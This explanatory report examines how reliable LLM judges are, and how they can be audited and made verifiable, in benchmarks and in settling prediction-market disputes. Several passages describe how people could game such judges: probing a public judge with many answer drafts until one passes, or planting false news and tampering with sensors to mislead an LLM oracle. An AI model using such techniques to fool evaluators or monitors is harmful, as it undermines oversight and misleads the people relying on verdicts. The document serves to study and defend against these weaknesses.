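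Human labels from another model, period or task can make the correction wrong. Suppose an operator reuses labels from an older model whose answers were good only half the time. The judge passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, so it passed 55% of the older model's answers (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20), which is 5 points too many. Basic prediction-powered inference would then subtract 5 points from model B's 74% and report 69%, when the true rate is 77.1%. The sensitivity and specificity formula would still give 77.1%, and Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. But it works only if the judge's error rates stay the same on the new answers, and in the biology test they didn't.

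Landesberg and Narayan recommend auditing each new model or period by labelling 50 to 200 of its answers and testing whether the corrected scores are right on average. In their experiment, three ordinary model set-ups passed. A set-up designed to be unhelpful failed because its corrected score was 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. The reference labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that the audit can detect a large shift, but it doesn't show how well the scores match human opinion. A small audit could also easily miss a bias of 5 points, since the margin of error is about 7 points with 100 labels and error rates like those for model B.

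None of these methods corrects errors in the human labels, because they all estimate what the labellers would have said about every answer. If labellers wrongly fail 5% of good answers and wrongly pass 5% of bad ones, they will pass 74.4% of model B's answers instead of the correct 77.1%, and even a perfect correction will give 74.4%. Collecting more labels with the same error rates narrows the interval around 74.4% but does not move it towards 77.1%.

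The correction applies only to averages. It can show that the judge wrongly fails one good answer in ten, but not which answers, so it doesn't help an applicant whose good essay the judge failed.

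## Fixing, recording and disclosing the judging procedure

An applicant who thinks the judge wrongly failed her essay needs to know how that particular verdict came about. An outsider can check it only if the operator fixed the procedure beforehand and kept a record of every step. For each verdict, the operator should store:

- the question, the candidate answers and the order in which the judge saw them
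- the exact model version, not just a product name
- the complete prompt, including the whole rubric
- the temperature, the reasoning budget, the length limit and any forced output format
- the judge's raw reply
- the program's reading of that reply, and the rule for replies it can't read
- the rule that turns verdicts into a score, including how it treats ties

Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* lists four parts of a judge: a model, its settings, a system prompt and a grading prompt. An operator who fixes only those four can still change the result afterwards by interpreting the judge's replies differently or combining its verdicts another way.

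The complete prompt matters because a judge's verdict on one rule can depend on which other rules are in the prompt. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 judge a chatbot's reply that called melatonin generally safe for a ten-year-old and didn't suggest seeing a doctor. The judge found a violation when the prompt contained only a rule against regulated advice, but none when it contained the whole Model Spec, OpenAI's long list of rules for its models. The inconsistency grew with the number of rules, and it nearly always made judges more lenient. An auditor who tests only the disputed rule may therefore get a different verdict even though nobody has tampered with anything.

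Without a record, a change in the procedure can also look like a change in the product. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses 21 judges to flag bad replies from its chatbot. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports that only 0.6% of the flags were correct at first. The company then softened the rubrics, chose a suitable model for each judge and flagged a reply only if it failed in every repeated run. False flags fell by 99%, and 49% of the remaining flags were correct. Someone who saw only the number of flags would have concluded that the chatbot had improved greatly.

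### What one hidden rule can do

Yang and colleagues propose a minimum list of what anyone who publishes judged results should report. In simplified form:

| Risk | What to report |
|---|---|
| The score covers fewer items than readers think | Number of valid items, number with readable verdicts, treatment of ties |
| The parser changes the result | Share of readable replies, rule for the rest |
| Order or length affects the ranking | Results with the answers swapped and with padding added |
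| Judges on a panel share errors | Correlation between their errors, as well as panel size |
| Nobody can trace what a debate changed | Raw replies, parser status, verdicts from every round |
| Readers overinterpret small differences | Paired tests, correction for the number of tests, margins of error |

The list leaves out the model version, the prompt and the sampling settings, so operators should add those.

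The researchers' own debate experiment shows why the parser belongs on the list. Their program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A, and kept the previous verdict whenever it couldn't read a later one. A judge that never gave a readable reply would therefore have been recorded as voting for A throughout.

Unreadable replies can be common. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026), a researcher at Google, couldn't read about 24% of the replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Suppose a judge with that failure rate compares models X and Y on 500 questions and always sees X's answer as A. It leaves 120 replies unreadable, and in the other 380 it prefers X 171 times and Y 209 times. The rule for unreadable replies then decides who wins:

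| Unreadable replies | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Count as ties | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| Count as "A" | 58.2% | 41.8% |

If Y's answers had been shown as A instead, the last rule would have given X only 34.2%. Shuffling the answers removes this advantage on average, but the rule still moves both scores towards 50%. Leaving out unreadable replies is safer, though it skews the result if they occur mostly on one kind of question.

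Ayyagari traced the failures to replies that hit the length limit before reaching a verdict, probably because the judge had started repeating itself. A very small reasoning budget made this more likely. In the main experiment, forcing the replies into a fixed format made at least 99.8% of them readable, so the rule for handling unreadable replies hardly matters there.

Panels also need a rule for missing votes. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes 14 models that checked feedback on faulty computer programs. About 9.7% of their outputs were malformed or missing, and majority voting was very sensitive to these gaps. If eight of the 14 must object for the panel to reject feedback, one lost reply can turn a rejection into a pass. Rejecting whenever at least four judges objected was far less sensitive, and it cut the largest error from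 14.8% to 2.8%. A threshold that low works for lenient judges, but with strict ones it would reject a lot of good feedback.

### Why a second run can give a different verdict

The obvious way to check a verdict is to rerun the judge on the same input, but the same model may no longer be available. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro but had to abandon the comparison when the provider withdrew the older one during the study. Even a small version change, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, reversed the order of about 5 of the 45 pairs among ten models. If the provider makes such a switch without notice, the operator won't know that the old answers need grading again.

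A fixed model version at temperature 0 can also give different verdicts on the same answer. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and so does adding 0.4 again, but adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, which brings the total to 101. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the sums. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on several models and types of graphics processor. It was negligible for words with a probability near 0 or 1, and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding therefore matters most where the judge's next word is uncertain, and one different word early in an explanation can change the verdict.

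Ayyagari measured how often this happens by running four judges ten times each on the same answers. The chance that two runs disagreed about a comparison ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All four judges ran on one cloud platform, and the study did not establish the causes. The true rates may be higher, because the platform may sometimes have returned a stored reply instead of running the judge again.

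For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard, the chance that two runs disagreed was 4.9%. The verdict stayed the same across ten runs in 87.5% of the comparisons, and in the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time (0.125 × 0.396 = 0.049). People are most likely to dispute close verdicts, so 39.6% is the better guide for an appeal. A rerun doesn't prove such a verdict faulty by reversing it or strongly support it by repeating it.

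Reruns are a better check on a whole leaderboard. With Gemini as the judge, the top five models were the same in every run. With Sonnet 4.5, the top three differed in more than half of the pairs of runs. Ayyagari recommends running each judge at least five times, publishing the flip rate with a margin of error, reporting results from more than one judge, and noting which neighbouring models the data can't separate. On Arena-Hard, Gemini couldn't reliably separate six of the nine neighbouring pairs. Most of that uncertainty came from the limited number of questions, so a perfectly repeatable judge wouldn't have removed it.

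*The Stability Trap* (2026), a study of judges that check whether instructions have been followed, found that a judge can repeat its verdict on a rerun but give different reasons for it. The paper recommends using a program to check everything a program can check, which also makes that part of the procedure repeatable.

### What open weights, archives, commitments and proofs establish

*Open weights.* If anyone can download the judge, its provider can't withdraw it or change it unannounced. An auditor can run it for the price of the hardware, but may not get the same text as the original run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested two open models five times at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text in all five runs on 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B on 17.6%. These figures overstate the problem for judging, because different wording often leads to the same verdict. Publishing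 the weights also doesn't prove that the operator used that model for the original verdict.

Archived replies let readers check results without repeating a run. Soumik published the stored result for every item under all nine of his set-ups, so anyone can recount his results under another rule for ties without paying for new verdicts. Storage costs very little, and archiving is the remedy to adopt first. But readers have to trust the archive, because an operator could invent or edit a reply, or leave out a run that went badly.

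*Commitments.* A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the text changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same string. To commit to a text m, an operator publishes

c = Hash(m ‖ r),

where r is a random string joined to m. The operator reveals m and r later, and anyone can recompute c. The random string matters when m is short. If m were just a mark from 1 to 10, anyone could hash all ten marks and see which one matched.

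*TOKI* (2026), a system for managing the memory of AI agents, stores a hash of every prompt its judge receives and every reply the judge gives. A reviewer can then match each score to its prompt and reply without calling the judge again. The hashes protect well against mix-ups. They protect against a dishonest operator only if an outsider receives them at the time of judging, because someone who holds both the reply and its hash can replace both.

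*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) uses a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. The judge marks an anonymous answer and publishes a hash of the mark. The candidate then reveals its name, the judge publishes the mark, and a program checks it against the hash. This proves that nobody changed the mark after the candidate revealed its name, but not that the judge was blind, because an operator could give it the name in advance, or run it several times and commit to the most convenient mark.

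Their pilot is also weak evidence that names affect marks. Seven judges marked answers to 58 questions with and without the author's name. GLM 5.1 gave the Indian model Sarvam M 7 more points on questions about the geopolitics of computer chips when the name was included (p = 0.02). Over all 29 opinion questions, the difference was 2.7 points and not significant. Across the study's two overall comparisons, three of the 36 pairings of judge and author had a p-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about two. The earlier tests with invented author labels are better evidence for judging blind.

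An operator could also protect a test of the judge by committing to the judge before an outsider chooses the test answers. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer similarly commits to a model before the auditor chooses how to evaluate it, so the developer can't tune the model to the evaluation. A betting contract can likewise name its judge and prompt before anyone places a bet.

*Verifiable computation.* A commitment doesn't prove that the operator used the model and prompt it committed to. Verifiable computation can prove that a particular program turned a particular input into a particular output, without revealing private material such as the model's weights. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes two ways to do this. Trusted hardware runs the program in a protected part of a chip at close to normal speed, but everyone has to trust the chip. Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics rather than trusted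 hardware, but they require far more computation. For large language models they take minutes per query, according to *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a less computationally demanding method based on commitments to the model's internal calculations.

At two minutes each, 1,000 proofs would take 33 hours on one machine. An auditor can request fewer proofs by choosing verdicts at random after the operator has committed to all of them. If the operator falsified 5% of the verdicts, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one falsified verdict. The standard form of verifiable computation also requires a program that always gives the same output for the same input, so the operator has to control the rounding differences that can occur on ordinary servers.

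| Remedy | What an outsider can establish | What remains open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Whether the judge usually gives the same verdict | Whether the operator used this judge | Hardware to run it |
| Archived replies | Whether the operator parsed and counted correctly | Whether the archive is genuine and complete | Storage |
| Hashed commitment | Whether anything changed after the commitment | Whether the operator used what it committed to | Almost nothing |
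| Trusted hardware | Whether the stated program ran | Whether the chip is secure | Close to normal running |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether the committed model gave this reply | Whether the verdict is right | Minutes per verdict |

The last open question applies to every row. Proving that the judge received a biased prompt does not make the prompt less biased. For most benchmarks, archived replies with a published hash are enough. Proofs are worthwhile mainly where a lot of money depends on a verdict and the operator has a reason to cheat.

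### Audit tools and guidance

Operators can test a judge with the Judge Reliability Harness, which Dev and colleagues at the research organisation RAND published as free software in March 2026. A language model rewrites answers from a benchmark, for instance by adding blank lines, paraphrasing, lengthening them, or changing them so they break the rubric. A person can accept, correct or reject each rewrite. The judge then grades the results, and the software reports how often the judge gave the expected verdict and how much the grading cost.

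Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes disturb judges more than paraphrasing does. Their figures for student essays don't support this well. Averaged over four judges, the marks were as expected for 35% to 53% of the reformatted essays and 60% of the paraphrased ones, but for only 38% of the unchanged essays. The tool apparently compares each mark with a reference label, not with the judge's original mark, so a low figure may mean only that the original mark also differed from the label. On one of the safety benchmarks, paraphrasing disturbed the judges more than formatting did. Most of the tests also used only ten items, and 7 correct verdicts out of 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 90%. The tool is useful, but operators should run it on more items and compare every result with the one for unchanged copies.

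In October 2026, Google published a three-part method for auditing judges, which Lagonsin (2026) summarises in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Teams should first have the judge mark the same output several times and measure how much the marks vary. They should then compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. Finally, they should split the task among several judges with one criterion each, and run at least two different models on the same output.

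Most of this agrees with the research, including the five-step protocol for validating a judge. However, large swings in the marks, which Google treats as a sign of an ambiguous rubric, may come from the model instead, since Ayyagari's judges differed about fortyfold in stability on the same task. Google also suggests that agreement between models can reveal a decline in quality without immediate human review. That works when only one model gets worse, but not when the models share a mistake, as they often do. The method, as Lagonsin describes it, helps a company check its own judge but gives outsiders nothing to inspect.

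The human labels need checking too. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* suggests that a lone expert relabel a random tenth of the items a week later, without seeing the first labels. If the two sets differ, the expert's standard isn't stable enough to test a judge against. The guide also suggests saving time by having an LLM draft labels for experts to correct. This is risky when the labels are used to test a judge, because experts may leave a plausible mistake uncorrected, and the judge will then seem to agree with them.

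FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese account of an October 2026 post on Netflix's technology blog, describes how Netflix maintains a judge that checks machine-written explanations of why a viewer might like a film. People re-mark about 300 of its verdicts every week, and the team adjusts the judge if it has drifted. A person must approve every change to the rubric before it takes effect, and the team can return to the previous version at once. With 300 checks, an error rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so one week's sample would reveal a serious failure but could easily miss a rise from 5% to 7%.

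### Publishing a judge or keeping it secret

Disclosing the model, prompt and rubric helps honest auditors, but it also lets someone who wants to game the judge test versions of an answer privately until one passes. Suppose each version of a bad answer has a 1% chance of passing by mistake, independently of the others. Someone who tries 300 versions has a 95% chance of finding at least one that passes, compared with 1% for someone who gets a single attempt at an unknown judge.

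Knowing which model is the judge can also influence how a competitor builds its product. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) found that LLM judges significantly favour search results ranked by an LLM. A company that knows the judge could use the same model to rank its results, and the evaluation would then partly measure the judge's agreement with itself.

The best argument for full disclosure is that outsiders find mistakes the operator missed. OpenAI published HealthBench's rubrics, so the researchers in Japan could find and correct errors in them. Anthropic also published the prompts and grading instructions for its test of political even-handedness. Full disclosure suits tests whose operators mainly want to learn something, and it gives small competitors the same information as large ones. It is least suitable when people can gain a lot from a single undeserved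 pass.

Secrecy works best when each person gets one attempt and learns only the result, as in many exams. It also suits internal checks such as those at Netflix, which doesn't name its judge model. But outsiders can't check a secret judge for bias, and current or former employees may know things about it that others don't. Secrecy also doesn't prevent tricks that work on most models, such as the reworded abstracts. And if people can submit repeatedly and see their scores, they can learn what the judge scores highly without seeing its prompt, as a model does in training.

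An operator can instead publish the procedure after judging. It commits to the model, prompt and test items beforehand, collects all the answers, judges them and then reveals everything. Nobody can probe the judge before the deadline, and the operator can't change it afterwards. Pardasani and Singh's protocol already handles marks this way, and the same technique works for prompts. The operator must also publish the number of commitments, or it could commit to ten prompts and reveal only the one whose results it likes. This policy suits contests with a single deadline. Its main disadvantage is that participants can't see exactly how the judging will work beforehand, although the operator can publish the criteria early and hold back only the test items and the exact wording of the prompt. The operator also has to write new test items for each round, because the revealed ones are no longer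 secret.

The operator can also publish several judges and draw one at random for each answer. *Judging judges*, from the software company DataRobot, describes a trial of random selection from a pool of open models, though the trial studied accuracy and cost, not manipulation. A random draw protects better than a majority vote against a trick that fools most of the judges, but worse against one that fools only a minority. With five judges, a trick that fools one of them succeeds 20% of the time under a random draw and never under a majority vote. A trick that fools three succeeds 60% of the time under a random draw and always under a majority vote.

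A random draw needs two safeguards. The operator must not be able to redraw until it gets a result it likes, so the draw should depend on something public that nobody controls, such as a later lottery number. The operator must also limit resubmissions, because someone with a 20% chance of passing each attempt has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten. Random choice is hard to defend to an applicant who failed when another judge in the pool would have passed her. It is easier to justify for a benchmark with hundreds of items, where lucky and unlucky draws largely cancel out.

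These policies can apply to different parts of the same procedure. An operator risks little by publishing, before judging starts, the criteria, the parser and the rule for adding up verdicts, because knowing how a program counts ties doesn't help anyone write a deceptive answer. The test items and the exact prompt are more useful to a cheat, so they can stay secret until judging ends. The raw replies should then go into a public archive, unless they contain private material such as applicants' essays. In that case each applicant can receive her own record, and an independent auditor can see the rest.

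## LLM judges that settle bets and disputes

On a prediction market, people buy contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone has to rule on what happened, and the ruling decides which side gets the money. Traders want to know beforehand how the ruling will work, and they won't bet against the person who makes it. If a contract is large enough, someone will find it worthwhile to bribe voters or fake evidence. Prediction markets therefore need judges that are transparent, neutral and hard to manipulate.

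### How token holders settle disputes

Polymarket, a large prediction market, leaves disputed outcomes to people who hold a digital token called UMA. Anyone can propose an outcome if they post a bond, and the outcome stands if nobody objects within a set period of two hours to two days. If someone objects and also posts a bond, the token holders vote, and their votes are weighted by the tokens behind them. Voters on the losing side pay a penalty, which gives small holders a reason to follow the large ones. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that people dispute only about 1.5% of proposals.

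One disputed contract, on whether President Zelensky of Ukraine would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025, drew more than $200 million in trades. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, which the BBC and the New York Post called a suit. The market first resolved to "yes". Some traders objected that he wore no tie and that the pieces didn't match, and the token holders voted "no". *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that angry traders blamed centralised control and subjective interpretation, while UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied any manipulation.

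Other disputes are decided by voting power rather than the meaning of a word. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* describes a contract on whether Ukraine would sign a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. A single holder of more than 25% of UMA tokens forced a "yes", although there was no evidence of a deal. A quarter of all tokens is enough for a majority if fewer than half are used to vote.

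Gensyn also cites a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026, which found that nine accounts held nearly half the voting power in Polymarket disputes. In more than 300 disputes over the previous year, a voter had an open bet on the disputed market. A month later, the token holders who vote on disputes had to rule on a $345 million contract about peace between the US and Iran. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) explains that the two countries had announced an interim agreement, but the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. In July, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a lawsuit that alleges the process is open to manipulation. Other traders can't tell whether a voter with money at stake is voting honestly.

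### Fixing the judge before trading starts

In a January 2026 article for a16z crypto, Andrew Hall proposed that an LLM should make these rulings. Whoever creates a contract would choose an exact model version, a prompt and the sources the model may read, and record a commitment to them on a blockchain. Traders could inspect all of this before they bet. After the event, the model would run as specified and its verdict would decide who got paid.

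Hall checks the idea against his four requirements. The commitment makes the process transparent in advance, and the model has no stake in the outcome. Manipulation is harder because nobody can alter the model's weights, so an attacker has to corrupt its sources or, long beforehand, its training data. For accuracy, he relies on the rapid progress of reasoning models and notes that experiments are still under way.

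He also warns that a model may misread an article, invent a fact or apply the rules inconsistently, and that attackers could plant stories in small news outlets. If every contract has a different judge, traders will find it hard to compare contracts and their money will be spread thinly across them. Hall therefore recommends trying LLM judges on small contracts first and agreeing on well-tested defaults. People would still choose which models to trust and decide what to do about obviously wrong verdicts.

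On errors, Hall argues that a judge has to be predictable rather than perfect, because traders can allow for its known quirks. This protects the traders, but not people who use the price as a forecast. Suppose a judge rules "yes" in 90% of cases where the event happened and in 20% of cases where it didn't. If an event has a probability of 10%, the chance of a "yes" ruling is

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.27,

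so the contract should trade at about 27 cents. A newspaper that reported this price as a probability would make the event look almost three times as likely as it is.

A commitment also locks in any mistake in the contract. One contract on when a US government shutdown would end relied on the Office of Personnel Management's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November 2025, but the website showed a shutdown until the 13th, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. An LLM instructed to follow that website would have ruled the same way. For long contracts, an open-weights model is safer because a provider could withdraw a closed model before the contract ends.

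Hall's publisher, an investor in this industry, also backs Gensyn, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*. Hall works with the publisher's research lab and advises technology companies and blockchain protocols.

### Credible neutrality and the vote needed to overturn a verdict

Gensyn, which builds AI systems for settling markets, gives a formal definition of credible neutrality, one of Hall's four requirements. Let Y be the true outcome, W the state of the world, θ (theta) the bets that people hold, and Ŷ the judge's report. The report is credibly neutral if

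Pr(Ŷ | Y, W, θ) = Pr(Ŷ | Y, W).

Once someone knows the truth and the state of the world, W, learning who has bet what doesn't help them predict the report. For a contract on rain, W includes the actual weather and every forecast and news story about it. The report may change if the news changes, but not merely because someone bets a million dollars on rain.

People who propose outcomes on UMA don't meet this condition, because they can see the bets and may hold some themselves. UMA's AI tool, OOTruthBot, doesn't seem to meet it either. According to Kota, the tool checks a model's answer against live Polymarket prices, so a trader who moves the price might influence the answer.

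In Gensyn's design, an LLM makes the first report and token holders can overturn it, but only with a share α of the vote. Suppose the LLM is wrong with probability e. One dishonest person controls part of the vote, and everyone else votes for the truth. When the report is right, the dishonest voter has to overturn it, which takes a share α. When it is wrong, they only have to prevent a correction, which takes just over 1 − α. Gensyn measures how easy each attack is by subtracting the necessary share from 1, multiplies this by the probability of that situation, and takes the larger result:

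vulnerability = max{ (1 − e)(1 − α), eα }.

A higher threshold α makes a correct report harder to overturn but a wrong one easier to defend. The vulnerability is lowest where the two terms are equal:

(1 − e)(1 − α) = eα
1 − e − α + eα = eα
α = 1 − e.

At that threshold, the vulnerability is e(1 − e). If the judge isn't neutral, bettors may be able to push its error rate anywhere between 0 and 1. The worst-case vulnerability is then the larger of α and 1 − α, which is lowest, at 0.5, when α = 1/2. By this measure, UMA's simple majority is the best rule for a report that bettors can influence.

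For a neutral judge with an error rate of 5%, the best threshold is 95% and the vulnerability is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, less than a tenth of UMA's. But this number is not the probability of a wrong payout. The following table shows which contracts a dishonest voter could settle wrongly with such a judge if everyone else votes honestly:

| Dishonest share of the vote | Simple majority to overturn | 95% to overturn |
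|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | None | None |
| Between 5% and 50% | None | The 5% that the judge gets wrong |
| Between 50% and 95% | All | The 5% that the judge gets wrong |
| Over 95% | All | All |

The higher threshold is a great improvement if one person or group controls most of the vote. Otherwise it makes things worse, because anyone with just over 5% of the vote can block the correction of a wrong verdict. The nine largest UMA accounts have a little over 5% each on average, so one or two of them could block a correction.

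The assumption about the other voters is also demanding, because they must all be honest and know the right answer. Honest people disagreed about whether Zelensky wore a suit. With a 95% threshold for overturning the model's verdict, a wrong verdict stands if 6% of voters sincerely make the same mistake as the model, even though nobody has cheated. This makes the model's verdict practically final on questions that people dispute in good faith.

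Gensyn offers two refinements. The first applies to contracts with several possible outcomes, where an attacker who has bet on one wrong outcome benefits only from errors that favour that outcome. With five candidates in an election and a 5% error rate spread evenly over the four losers, each loser gets 1.25%, and the vulnerability falls to about 0.012. Gensyn acknowledges that LLMs' errors are rarely spread evenly. The second refinement is for the operator to set the threshold separately for each contract, for instance at 80% when the model is 80% confident. This works only if the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right and bettors can't influence that confidence.

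### When someone tampers with the evidence

A judge can meet Gensyn's definition of neutrality and still be misled by planted evidence. The definition requires the judge's report to depend only on the truth and the state of the world. If a bettor edits the online map that a contract on Ukraine depends on, the edit becomes part of the state of the world, so a judge that relies on it still counts as neutral. Gensyn treats the reliability of sources as a separate requirement, which it plans to cover later.

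Tampering also undermines the calculation, which assumes that bettors can't raise the error rate e. The high threshold then helps an attacker who has fooled the model. They need just over 5% of the vote to protect the false verdict under the 95% rule, but about half under a simple majority.

In April 2026, a contract on the temperature in Paris paid out according to a single airport sensor. The sensor's readings contradicted every other weather source in the city, and one trader won more than $21,000. The authorities are investigating whether someone tampered with the sensor, perhaps with a hairdryer. An LLM with fixed weights and instructions to read that sensor would have been just as wrong. Using the median reading from several stations would have been a better defence and would not have required an LLM.

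Kalshi, another large prediction market, now uses data from The Weather Company to verify some of its weather contracts (Gil, 2026, *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*). A company with a reputation to protect is probably harder to corrupt than one thermometer is to tamper with. But The Weather Company is still a single supplier, and it does business with Kalshi, whose probabilities it will show in its weather app.

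News reports are harder to protect than temperature readings, because ten websites may all repeat the same false story. The model also has to check that the contract allows each source. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro tended to trust the excerpts in search results without making this check.

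If the judge is public, an attacker can also test drafts of a false article on it until one produces the desired verdict. A contract can reduce this risk by requiring reports from several outlets that did their own reporting, and by delaying the verdict for a few days so the outlets have time to correct mistakes.

### How often models rule correctly

Wen and colleagues tested whether models with web access would have ruled as UMA's voters did. They collected 259 Polymarket disputes that had ended in a ruling, asked five models about each one three times, and took each model's majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the vote in 89.6% of disputes, Qwen Max in 89.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.0%, differences too small to rank the three. GPT-4o agreed in 78.4%, and a version of GPT-4o made for web search in 71.4%. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96% of disputes, compared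 with 64% for GPT-4o.

A model that agrees with a contested vote may still be wrong, because the voters may be wrong. Uninvolved people would have to review the 27 disputes in which DeepSeek and the voters differed to find out who was right. Some models may also have found the result of the vote, because the researchers told them to use only information from before it but didn't block later pages.

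Two other tests used mostly undisputed contracts, for which the official outcome is a better guide to the truth. Vass, Ward and Zintus-art (2025), in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, tested a system based on GPT-4o on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. They published the results through Chainlink, whose network supplies outside data to blockchains. In May 2026, Kota tested three models on 1,189 Kalshi questions: DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and a model from OpenAI, which the text identifies as GPT-5 nano and the tables as GPT-4o. All three read the same search results, and their votes counted in proportion to their confidence. Accuracy varied widely by subject:

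| Subject | Vass and colleagues | Kota |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 99.7% | 92.9% |
| Politics | 84.3% | 79.4% |
| Cryptocurrency | 85.0% | 66.1% |
| Companies | – | 58.0% |
| All questions | 89.3% | 83.4% |

Vass and colleagues got better results, perhaps partly because they chose only outcomes from markets with more than $100,000 in trades, which usually get more news coverage. Kota's overall figure is less impressive given that a program that always answered "no" would have scored 59%. On questions about companies, the models did no better than that. By Gensyn's formula, the best threshold for overturning a verdict would range from about 93% for sports to 58% for companies, so one threshold can't suit every contract.

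Many errors came from missing evidence. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 before the end of 2025. It did, but the search returned only old forecasts, and all three models answered "no" because the results included no report of the rise. They made the same mistake about whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*. A program that reads official price data would have answered the index question more reliably than any LLM.

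In all four of Kota's examples of errors that the models shared, the right answer was "yes" and the models answered "no". Four examples don't establish a pattern, but models that treat a lack of reports as evidence that an event didn't happen will tend to make this kind of error. Bettors could exploit that by buying "no" on events that get little coverage.

When Kota had the three models read each other's reasons before giving a final answer, accuracy was only 76.1%. Kota blames persuasive but wrong arguments. The published counts don't support that explanation, because the models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. Before the models saw each other's reasons, their answers must already have been about 6 points less accurate than in the version without discussion. Some other difference between the two runs probably caused most of the drop.

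Newer models have done better on clear questions. Bosse and colleagues had three Gemini 3 Pro agents search the web to settle 1,499 forecasting questions, with Claude Opus 4.5 as a tie-breaker. An expert checked 100 of the results and found four errors, from which the researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9% (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%). About 5% is therefore realistic for well-written questions, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. But the researchers had filtered out questions that looked ambiguous, and ambiguous contracts are the ones that people dispute.

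Two of the four errors were on questions that should have had no verdict, because the permitted sources had not published the necessary data. The three Gemini agents never withheld a verdict on any of the 1,499 questions. A judge that settles bets needs to be able to declare a contract void, and operators should test whether it does so when appropriate.

### Appeals to people

Kota suggests accepting verdicts automatically when all three models agree and their average confidence is above the median, and sending the rest to people. Verdicts that met both conditions were right on 97.9% of 563 questions. When the models disagreed, they were right only 57.8% of the time, and their confidence gave almost no indication of which verdicts were right.

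That would leave 626 of the 1,189 questions. The expert in the study by Bosse and colleagues needed 13 minutes per question, so checking all 626 would take about 136 hours. That much work is reasonable when millions of dollars depend on the outcomes, but not for thousands of small bets. The 97.9% may be slightly too high for new questions, because Kota set the cut-off using the same questions.

About 12 of the 563 confident unanimous verdicts were wrong, so traders should be able to appeal those too. The trader who stands to lose has a strong reason to search for evidence that the models missed, such as a broadcast in which Glen Powell hosts the show. The appeal should go to someone who hasn't seen the first verdict, rather than back to the same model. That model might give way to any challenge, as the judges Dutta and Moharir tested often did.

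Deciding who should hear the appeal is harder. A vote of UMA holders would bring back the conflicts of interest that the LLM was supposed to remove. Kalshi uses its own staff and a review committee for ambiguous cases, so traders know who is responsible but have to trust the company. For insurance-like contracts on a borrower's debt, committees of large market participants decide whether the borrower has defaulted. According to Hall, critics complain about secrecy and conflicts of interest in those committees too. Gensyn suggests a series of appeals in which a trader can pay to have a stronger model review the verdict, with a token vote only as the last resort. The stronger model may still make the same mistakes as the first.

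A small panel of people who have no bets on the contract would be a better last resort. The operator could draw them at random after the appeal is filed, so that nobody knows beforehand whom to bribe. It could also charge appellants a fee and refund it if they win.

Any right of appeal makes the outcome less certain than Hall promises, because traders can no longer rely on the model alone. But without a right of appeal, the wrong people get paid even when the model makes an obvious mistake. The contract can reduce the uncertainty by listing the grounds for an appeal before trading starts, such as a factual error, a source that the rules don't allow or a rule that the model failed to apply. It should also set a deadline and name the people who will decide.

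### Predicting disputes from the wording

Clearer contracts would prevent some disputes. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a contract on whether Iran's leader Khamenei would be out of power, which counted him as out if he was "prevented from fulfilling his duties". Read literally, the contract might have paid out if a stuck lift had made him miss a meeting. A platform that settles thousands of contracts a month is likely to have at least one that depends on such an edge case.

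Researchers disagree about whether a model can identify contracts that will lead to disputes. Wen and colleagues tested four models on 1,098 contracts, half of which had led to a dispute. After seeing twelve other contracts as examples, the models had to predict which ones had been disputed from the rules and dates alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57.0% of the time and GPT-4o 40.0%. The researchers concluded that disputes come mainly from real-world events rather than unclear wording.

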